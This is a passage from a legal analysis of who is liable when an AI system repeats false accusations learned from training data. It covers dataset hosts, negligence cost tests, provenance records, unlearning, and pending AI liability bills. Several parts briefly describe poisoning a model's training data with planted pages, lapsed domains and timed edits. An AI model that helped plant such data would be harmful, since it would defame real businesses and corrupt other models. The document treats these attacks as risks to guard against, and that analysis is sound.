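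Anyone can look up a page in the archive, though, and a researcher who reads the story there has plainly received it. But that researcher probably wasn't a potential customer for windows in Ohio. Pellworth lost its orders because of the assistant's answers, so it would have to argue that those answers were a foreseeable repetition of text the host had distributed. The host knows that developers train on its archive, but it cannot know which pages will pass their filters or what a model will retain. Baack notes that Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also have their own crawlers, so the model might have learned the story from a different crawl.

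LAION could also argue that it only linked to the images. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Crookes v. Newton* (2011) that a link does not by itself publish the material it leads to, and American courts have reasoned similarly. This argument would not cover a defamatory caption. If a poisoner had bought a lapsed domain and put false material there, the host would never have possessed that material. Pellworth could complain only that the host had not provided hashes, and American courts rarely allow negligence claims for purely financial loss.

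If a court found that the host had published the text, the host's position would be much like a bookshop's, and its liability would depend on what it knew about that particular text. Vencu's 2021 remark would not be enough, because it expressed a general worry about billions of entries. The August 2022 report identified a single entry. Pellworth's letter should be equally specific, listing the addresses of the false pages and attaching the invoices that disprove them.

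Common Crawl's ability to act on the letter is disputed. Its director writes in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025) that editing an archive file after publication would break the file's integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and blocks them in its public search tools. A developer that downloads an old archive in bulk could therefore still receive the accusation. Common Crawl could reduce this problem by publishing a list of pages for developers to delete.

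### Section 230 and the host's own words

In the United States, the distributor rule may seldom matter, because hosts store pages that other people wrote and so have a better claim to Section 230 than developers do. In *Parker v. Google* (2006), a federal trial court held that Section 230 barred a defamation claim over Google's archive of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Common Crawl's archive seems very similar.

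Pellworth could reply that nobody "provided" the pages to Common Crawl, which collected them itself. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), an appeals court asked whether a reasonable service would have thought the material was meant for publication online. A public web page clearly is meant for that, unlike the telephone records that Accusearch bought.

The immunity would probably survive Pellworth's letter, and possibly even a judgment against the author. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer won a default judgment against someone who posted hostile reviews on Yelp, and an order that Yelp delete them. California's Supreme Court refused to enforce the order against Yelp, with three of the seven justices relying on Section 230.

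A host should keep this protection when it filters data, since the statute expressly covers providers of tools that "filter, screen, allow, or disallow content". Labels are riskier because they are the host's own statements. An automatic spam score is unlikely to defame anyone, but labeling Pellworth's website a "known scam" would be the host's accusation, whoever wrote the page. A host takes on the same risk when it writes training examples or has a model generate them. If a generated example calls Pellworth a fraud, the host is in much the same position as a developer whose assistant invents the claim.

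### The EU's hosting exemption

Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, the exemption that Google could not use in Munich, covers only information that a service stores at its users' request. Hugging Face fits this description well when a user uploads a dataset. Common Crawl and LAION do not, because the owners of the web pages never asked them to store anything. They are also non-profits that give their data away, so they might not meet the Act's definition of a service, which must be "normally provided for remuneration".

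Losing the exemption would not automatically make either of them liable, because a plaintiff would still have to win under national law. A German court, for example, would ask whether LAION had contributed to the violation and could stop it.

For Hugging Face, the main question would be when a complaint amounts to knowledge of illegal content. Under Article 16, a complaint does if a careful host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A complaint about a confirmed abuse image easily meets that test, but a letter claiming that a customer's story is false often will not. Pellworth's letter would be stronger if it enclosed a judgment against the story's author.

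| What the host does | Section 230 | Article 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stores datasets that users upload | Very probably protects it | Protects it until it knows of the illegality, and afterwards if it acts promptly |
| Crawls web pages and distributes them unchanged | Probably protects it | Probably does not apply |
| Distributes links with captions copied from the web | Probably protects it | Probably does not apply |
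| Selects pages with an automatic quality filter | Probably protects it, with some doubt in the Third Circuit after *Anderson* | Depends on whether users supplied the pages |
| Writes or generates training examples | Very probably does not protect it | Does not apply |

People with a complaint against a European host may find the GDPR more useful than defamation law. After speaking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) acknowledged that Article 17, the right to erasure, required it to delete the abuse data immediately. A person falsely called a criminal in a caption could also request erasure, but Pellworth could not, because it is a company.

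### Copyright suits against hosts

The existing suits against hosts mostly concern copyright, which Section 230 does not cover. The photographer Robert Kneschke found his pictures in a LAION dataset in 2023 and asked LAION to remove them. LAION replied that it "only maintains a database containing links", according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). It also billed him $979 for what it called an unjustified claim, 404 Media reports.

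LAION downloaded one of Robert Kneschke's photographs from a stock agency whose terms prohibited this, as Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* explains. He sued and lost in September 2024. Hamburg's Higher Regional Court dismissed his appeal in December 2025, applying an exception in German copyright law that permits data mining for scientific research. The case is now before the Federal Court of Justice. The copyright exception permits copying, so it would not be a defence to defamation.

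Common Crawl has had similar disputes with news publishers. In November 2025, The Atlantic reported that articles remained in its archives after it had agreed to remove them. Skrenta denies that Common Crawl misled anyone. In April 2026, a trade group representing 20 publishers demanded that Common Crawl honour their removal requests, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). Lawyers for another group, DCN, are considering whether Common Crawl's statements were "legally actionable fraudulent or negligent misrepresentations", Press Gazette reports. If Common Crawl told Pellworth that it had removed the false pages when it hadn't, Pellworth might have a similar complaint. Section 230 would be less of an obstacle, because the assurance would be Common Crawl's own statement.

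The New York Times and a group of regional newspapers have accused Brave, which makes a web browser and a search engine, of selling scraped articles to AI companies, according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*. This is also a copyright dispute, but a company that selects data and sells it for training would attract less sympathy in a defamation case than a non-profit archive would.

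### Should hosts be responsible?

The best argument for making hosts responsible is that one correction can protect many models. Developers reuse the same few filtered versions of Common Crawl, so a false story in one of them may reach assistants from a dozen companies. Removing the story once at the host takes less work than having Pellworth find and write to every developer. Hosts can also publish hashes with little effort, but some did so only after researchers had demonstrated the attack.

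Without some liability, everyone involved can also say that someone else is responsible. When the abuse images were discovered, LAION said it offered only links, Hugging Face said that users were responsible for what they uploaded, and Stability AI, one of the companies behind Stable Diffusion, said it had trained its models on a filtered subset. A rule that makes hosts liable only for what they know about can give them a reason not to look. Bryce Westlake, a forensic scientist, told 404 Media that dataset makers probably ignore abuse images because drawing attention to the problem would oblige them to do something about it.

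However, the developer has far more control over the harm than the host does. It decides which data to use, and can test the finished model and block a known false answer. LAION strongly advises against using its datasets in commercial products. A host with a small staff cannot investigate billions of statements, so under a strict rule it would delete whatever anyone complained about. Historians and people who study misinformation need some of the false text that would be deleted. Tian and Rizoiu, for example, could not have run their bushfire experiment without the misleading posts.

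Liability could also discourage openness. Thiel could inspect LAION-5B because LAION had published it, while most large developers do not disclose their training data. Baack finds that Common Crawl has made AI easier to scrutinise and has allowed research outside the richest companies. If hosts had to pay for every falsehood in a public dataset, many would close their archives, and developers with secret datasets would be least affected.

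These objections are convincing against a duty to check whether text is true, but much less so against a duty to respond to a specific, well-documented complaint. Seven months was too long to respond to the August 2022 report, and would be too long for a letter that lists the false pages about Pellworth and encloses a court judgment. A host could answer such a letter by flagging the pages as false and telling developers to leave them out of training, while keeping the originals available to researchers.

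## What reasonable care with training data would require

Walters lost on negligence partly because he could not name a precaution that OpenAI had failed to take. Pellworth Windows would have to name one and show that it was part of the standard of care, the level of precaution that negligence law requires. No court appears to have set that standard for training data, so lawyers will have to argue from older cases, the two most useful of which are about barges.

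### Custom and cost

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when they met a gale off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. The weather bureau had broadcast forecasts by radio, and the masters of some other tows had heard one and taken shelter. The two tugs carried only their masters' private radios, which did not work. Only one towing company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios, so the tugs' owner could argue that it had followed the industry's usual practice.

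Hand (1932), in *The Tj Hooper*, held the owner liable anyway. Writing for a federal appeals court, he said that courts must decide for themselves what care requires because an industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", though he accepted that common practice is usually prudent. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had received a forecast like that evening's, which connected the missing radio to the loss.

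Pellworth also needs a practical precaution and evidence that it would have stopped the fraud story. Under Hand's reasoning, the "industry-leading efforts" that helped OpenAI in *Walters* would count in a developer's favour but would not be decisive. However, Hand was applying federal maritime law, and states may give custom more weight, as Georgia does for professions.

Industry custom can also help a plaintiff. Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters* reproduces *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), in which a New York tenant injured by a glass bathtub enclosure had evidence that shatterproof glass was becoming standard. If several developers start testing their models' answers about named businesses, Pellworth can cite that practice against a developer that doesn't.

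The other case supplies a way to weigh costs. In January 1944, a group of barges broke loose in New York Harbor, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in one of them, the *Anna C*. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had left the evening before and nobody noticed the leak. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is careless if it omits a precaution for which

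B < P × L.

The holding was much narrower than the formula. Hand required an attendant only during daylight working hours, and thought custom might decide the question at night. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, and a ruined reputation is harder to value than a barge. The formula is still useful because both sides must state their assumptions to apply it. L must include the losses of everyone the precaution protects, not just the developer's legal bills, and the comparison should count only the risk that the precaution would remove.

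### Testing 100,000 names

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 100,000 people and companies, with 20 prompts for each. At $0.002 per prompt, the two million answers cost $4,000. Software flags 1,000 names with serious accusations, and a person checks each one for $15, which adds $15,000. Without the test, there is a 2% chance that false accusations will cause losses of $5 million. The expected loss is $100,000 and the test costs $19,000, so a careful developer would run the test.

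Reasonable care would not require paying people $30 million to review the whole training corpus. Even if the reviewers caught every falsehood, the review would cost 300 times the expected loss it prevented.

All these figures are invented, and some of them matter more than others.

| Changed assumption | Cost | Expected loss avoided | Is the test due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $19,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
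| Prompts use web search and cost $0.02 each | $55,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| The test prevents only half the losses | $19,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| The test prevents only a tenth of the losses | $19,000 | $10,000 | No |
| The software flags 10,000 names | $154,000 | $100,000 | No |
| The chance of the loss is 0.2% | $19,000 | $10,000 | No |
| The developer tests 12 versions a year, with the same yearly risk | $228,000 | $100,000 | Not for every version |

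Most of the money goes on human review and very little on the prompts, so a poor flagging system can make the test too expensive to be worth running. The 2% is the weakest number because a plaintiff can't estimate it without the developer's logs and earlier test results. The table leaves out the cost of fixing the problems the test finds.

A test of 20 prompts will detect a strong bias but may miss a mild one. If a model falsely accuses someone in 5% of its answers, the chance of seeing at least one accusation in 20 independent tries is about 64%. At 1%, the chance is only 18%. A developer that got 20 clean answers about Pellworth could not conclude that the model never accuses the company.

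Pellworth might not be among the 100,000 names. The test costs 19 cents per name, and the average expected loss is $1, but that average includes celebrities and large companies that people ask about constantly. For a regional window firm, the expected loss might be 5 cents, so the developer could reasonably leave it out.

After receiving Pellworth's letter, the developer could run 1,000 prompts about the firm for $2 and pay someone $50 to read a sample of the answers. If 70% of the answers contained the fraud story, further harm would be close to certain, and a single lost order is worth $14,000. So a developer that had no duty to look for this falsehood in advance could easily have a duty to deal with it once someone pointed it out.

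The letter would also justify a search of the training data that was too expensive before. At $1 a page, reading 200 pages that mention Pellworth costs $200, but the developer needs to be able to find those pages.

### Records of where the data came from

A useful record would list each document's address, collection date and hash, and the training runs that used it. Without such records, a developer may be unable to remove planted pages or show that a poisoner was to blame, though keeping them doesn't stop a model from defaming anyone.

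Developers can also search their data by content. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMoTrace, released in 2025, finds passages in trillions of words of training text that match a model's answer word for word, usually within seconds. It would probably find "Mrs Dunleavy of Toledo" if the planted pages used her name. It would miss a paraphrase, and a match does not prove that the passage caused the answer. OLMoTrace works because the institute publishes its training data, something large commercial developers generally do not do. In 2025, major developers averaged about 40 out of 100 on the Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index, down from 58 the year before, although the index's questions had also changed. A developer that discloses little to the public may still keep good internal records.

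### Filtering before training

Removing duplicates is the filtering step most relevant to Pellworth, since one angry customer's accusation could appear on forty websites. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found in 2022 that a widely used training dataset contained one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times. Models trained on the data with duplicates removed reproduced memorised text about ten times less often. Meta reported in 2024 that it had removed repeated pages, documents and lines from Llama 3's training data, along with websites containing a lot of personal information.

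A plaintiff could call deduplication an established practice. But it would not catch forty reworded versions of an accusation, and a poisoner who knows about the filter would vary the wording. It would also miss a false story that appears only once.

A developer, like a dataset host, cannot tell from the words alone whether an accusation is false. It could remove all accusations of crime against named people, but that would also remove accurate information about real frauds. Reasonable care probably requires only removing duplicates, obvious spam, and pages that a specific complaint has shown to be false.

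### Tests on named people and companies

Developers already run tests fairly similar to the one in the worked example. OpenAI's PersonQA tests models on facts about public figures. In April 2025, the company reported that its o3 model hallucinated on 33% of these questions and o4-mini on 48%. The test counts errors of every kind, from a wrong birthplace to a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime. Still, its use makes it hard to argue that testing answers about real people is impractical.

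Developers should also test what their models say about people who aren't famous. FActScore, a 2023 paper that introduced a test of the accuracy of AI-written biographies, found that models made more errors about obscure people. Good results on politicians are therefore weak evidence that a model will describe window installers accurately.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a test that compares a model's responses to 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political positions. Swapping Pellworth's name for another firm's in the same set of reviews applies a similar idea to companies. Such a test can reveal hostility that contains no false statement. Defamation law doesn't cover that kind of hostility, so a developer might have good commercial reasons to run the test without owing Pellworth a legal duty to run it.

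The results of all these tests depend on which questions are asked. A model may answer "Is Pellworth reliable?" fairly but disparage the company when a user asks which Ohio firms to avoid. Asking five differently worded questions four times each would be better than asking one question 20 times.

### Complaints, blocks and retraining

A complaint channel costs little and catches falsehoods that no test anticipated, but it misses those whose victims never find out. Google's form in the Munich case and its alleged apologies to Keene show that having a channel isn't enough. Someone has to compare the answer with its sources, and the complaint has to reach people who can change the product. A careful developer would also keep a record of the complaints it received and what it did about them. A company that knew about a false answer but waited a year to report it might face the argument that it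 should recover less, as the owner of the *Anna C* did in *Carroll Towing* for failing to look after its own barge.

Blocking a name is the quickest correction. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had actually helped expose the bribery. The block shows that OpenAI could keep a name out of ChatGPT's answers, but it also stopped true statements and affected everyone who shared the name. A narrower filter, like the one Volokh proposes for known falsehoods, would cost more to build.

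Changing the model is less dependable. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested methods for making a model forget chosen material. On average, about 21% of the material remained accessible afterwards. After compression to 4 bits per parameter, a common way to make models cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. A developer that had checked only the uncompressed model would have believed the correction worked.

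Hand's test would not require a developer to retrain a large model from scratch for one window company, because the cost would far exceed the expected harm. Removing the false pages before the next scheduled training run costs almost nothing, and the developer can keep its filter running until then. The developer should then test whether the new model produces the false story.

### What existing rules demand

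Several laws and guidelines already deal with training data or responsibility for AI. None was written mainly to protect reputations.

| Rule | What it requires or recommends | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026 | Developers of generative AI must post a summary of their training data, including its sources, any personal information and any cleaning | Individual pages, tests on named people and handling of complaints |
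| California's AB 316, in force since January 2026 | Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously | Any new duty of care |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models must document their data and publish a summary of it | Compensation for people or companies harmed |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) | Signatories follow agreed methods for documentation, copyright and severe risks | A process for correcting false statements about companies |
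| NIST's guidance on generative AI (2024) | Organisations should document the origin and history of training data | Binding force |
| CISA's guidance on AI data security (2025) | Organisations should track where data came from and check it with hashes and digital signatures | Binding force, and falsehoods that were there from the start |

Pellworth would learn little from an AB 2013 disclosure that a developer used public web pages, since it could have guessed that. The EU summary is more detailed. Its template calls for large developers to list the top 10% of websites they scraped, measured by the amount of content taken, but that list could easily omit forty small sites that copied one accusation. The EU AI Act also has stricter duties on data quality and bias, but these cover high-risk uses such as hiring and do not yet apply. They usually would not cover an ordinary assistant that answers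 questions about window companies.

California's AB 316 would bar a developer from defending itself by claiming that the model invented the fraud story autonomously. The developer could still dispute causation or foreseeability, or blame someone who poisoned the training data, because the statute preserves those defences.

The code of practice asks developers to give copyright holders a contact point for complaints. Developers that can do this would have trouble explaining why they could not also take complaints about false accusations. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

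The guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, may matter most in an American negligence case. CISA's document describes the attacks that use lapsed domains and timed edits, so a developer could hardly argue that they were unforeseeable. A court might admit the guidance as evidence of good practice, though following it would not prove that a developer had been careful about Pellworth.

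### Why the EU's product liability law does not help

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Pellworth cannot claim, both because it is a company and because its lost orders are a purely financial loss. A man whom an assistant falsely called a murderer could not claim for damage to his reputation either. If the accusation caused diagnosed depression, he might have an argument for compensation, but only for the illness and its consequences.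 Defamation law and the GDPR remain available, because the directive does not displace them.

That argument could also fail because the directive's recitals state that information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's highest court ruled against a reader of the Austrian newspaper *Krone* who injured her skin by following a column that said to leave grated horseradish on for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A court would have to decide whether an AI answer is more like the column or a malfunction of the software that produced it. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

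### The AI LEAD Act and its successors

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, comes closest of any American bill to a duty of care over training data. It defines harm to include "financial or reputational injury" and a product's design to include testing, fine-tuning and the selection of training data. A developer would be liable if its failure to use reasonable care in any of these steps caused the harm. For a defective design, the plaintiff would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative could have reduced the risk.

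This would suit a claim about trained-in bias well. The design also includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could be liable even if nobody intended the hostility. Plaintiffs would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, compared with one year for libel in Ohio.

Pellworth might still be unable to sue under the bill. Its definition of a claimant includes corporations, but the section that creates the right to sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. That may be a drafting mistake, since the bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer". The bill also makes developers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects. Strict liability for a false statement on a matter of public concern would conflict with *Gertz*, under which the Constitution requires at least some fault.

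Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. PRIA's *AI LEAD Act*, a page that tracks the bill, reports that two more senators, Peter Welch and Angus King, became cosponsors in March 2026, but lists no votes. As far as public records show, the bill is still with the Judiciary Committee. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends.

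Senator Marsha Blackburn reused much of its approach in a discussion draft released in March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that the draft would allow negligence and strict liability claims for reputational injury, and repeal Section 230 after two years. The draft would also require yearly independent audits of high-risk systems for political bias, though these might not detect a bias against a window company.

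The proposals from autumn 2026 mostly concern other dangers. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm done by AI agents, but an assistant that only answers questions may not count as an agent. A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy covers hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). In talks about catastrophic risks, senators have also discussed a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026).

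Democrats won both chambers in November and plan to propose AI liability legislation after they take control in January, but *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026) identifies no specific bill. The Trump administration prefers existing law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among those who think liability would work better than new rules, and notes that few precedents define how careful developers must be.

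States could act sooner. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI safety, has written a model state bill that would treat the most advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A bipartisan House draft might block such laws. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That could affect AB 2013, but probably not ordinary defamation law, which does not target AI development.

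### Free speech and the duty to be accurate

Two people became severely ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms to eat, and sued its American publisher. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (Sneed, 1991), the Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher. It held that the information in a book is not a product for strict liability purposes, and that a publisher has no duty to investigate whether its books are accurate. The judges worried that such duties would discourage people from publishing ideas.

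A developer could argue that it owes no care to a window company, since Putnam owed none to readers who nearly died. The stronger reply is that *Winter* was not a defamation case. Authors and publishers owe some care to the people they accuse, even when they owe none to readers who follow their advice. Putnam also neither wrote nor edited the book, as LexPlug's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* notes, whereas a developer trains the model that composes the answer. The court also suggested that software might be a product when it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

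In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, moved away from *Winter* when she let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* continue. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind Character.AI, and Google, after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot. According to AEI, Character.AI argued that courts had consistently used the First Amendment to dismiss negligence and product claims over harmful speech.

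The plaintiff's lawyers overstated this result. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) announced that the chatbot's outputs "are not protected speech". Conway's heading, as quoted in Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, said she was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech "at this stage". She also allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the ruling a mistake. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

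*Garcia* helps Pellworth less than it seems to. Conway treated the app as a product only for claims that arose from defects in its design, as opposed to the ideas it expressed, and Pellworth is complaining about what the answer expressed. It would also be awkward for Pellworth to argue that the answer was not speech, because a defamation claim requires a statement.

Calling the claim "negligent training" would not avoid the constitutional rules either. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to let a public figure escape the actual malice requirement by suing for emotional distress instead of libel. A court would probably require the same proof of falsity and fault from Pellworth, but Pellworth can accept that requirement. *Gertz* already allows a private plaintiff to recover for a negligent falsehood, so a duty to take reasonable care with false accusations adds little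 new burden on speech.

The free-speech objection is stronger if a judge decides what a model may be trained on. An order to remove hostile articles about a company from the training data would suppress opinions and true reports along with the libel. A developer should be able to meet its duty by testing the model's answers and correcting proven falsehoods, while still choosing its own training texts.

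### Keeping true criticism

Blocking every name that fails testing would spare developers the work of reviewing them, but it could do more harm than it prevents. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 flagged names belong to people and firms that really did what the model described. Blocking all 1,000 would protect the 100 that were wrongly described, but it would also hide 900 true warnings. If 20 homeowners then lost $10,000 each to crooked builders, the harm would be $200,000, twice the expected loss that the test was meant to prevent.

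The $15 review therefore makes the precaution reasonable, but that amount covers only a quick look at court records. If the records are unclear, the developer could keep the accusation and attribute it to its source, or have the assistant tell users that it could not confirm the claim.

A developer can be sued for a false accusation but rarely for leaving out a true one, so liability gives it a reason to block true accusations as well as false ones. To guard against dishonest complaints, a developer could ask complainants for documents, give reasons for blocking an accusation and let users challenge the decision. Courts could help by treating a documented decision to keep a well-sourced accusation as reasonable care, even if the accusation later turned out to be wrong.

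### What deployers owe

A deployer usually cannot see the training data or change the base model, so its duty of care should cover what it does control: the choice of model, the standing instructions, any fine-tuning, the pages retrieved and the handling of complaints.

The deployer may also be the company best placed to test for bias against Pellworth. A home improvement app that covers 400 Ohio installers knows which names to test. Running twenty prompts for each would cost $16 at the earlier price, and checking ten flagged firms would add $150. The developer could reasonably skip those firms, but an app that makes its money by recommending them would struggle to justify doing the same. The deployer should repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model or the deployer compresses it, since compression can undo a correction.

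A company is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming its chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the passenger about C$812. The passenger was a customer who had relied on the answer, so the case does not establish a duty to a disparaged outsider, but its reasoning about responsibility for a chatbot's statements would still apply.

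The AI LEAD Act would put less liability on deployers. A deployer that substantially modified a model or deliberately misused it would be liable as a developer. Otherwise, a court would have to release the deployer if the developer was in the case and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could be liable in its place. Deployers would therefore have a reason to check whether an unknown company could pay a judgment before choosing its cheap model.

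Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few deployers come close to that. But a small fine-tuning run can still create a bias, as the experiment with negative answers about Biden showed, so computing power is a poor measure of the care a deployer owes Pellworth. A deployer that fine-tunes on a contractor's examples should read a sample of them and test the model before and after fine-tuning.

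Pellworth should send its letter to both the developer and the deployer. Their contract should also require the deployer to forward complaints to the developer, because the same model may be generating the story in many other products.
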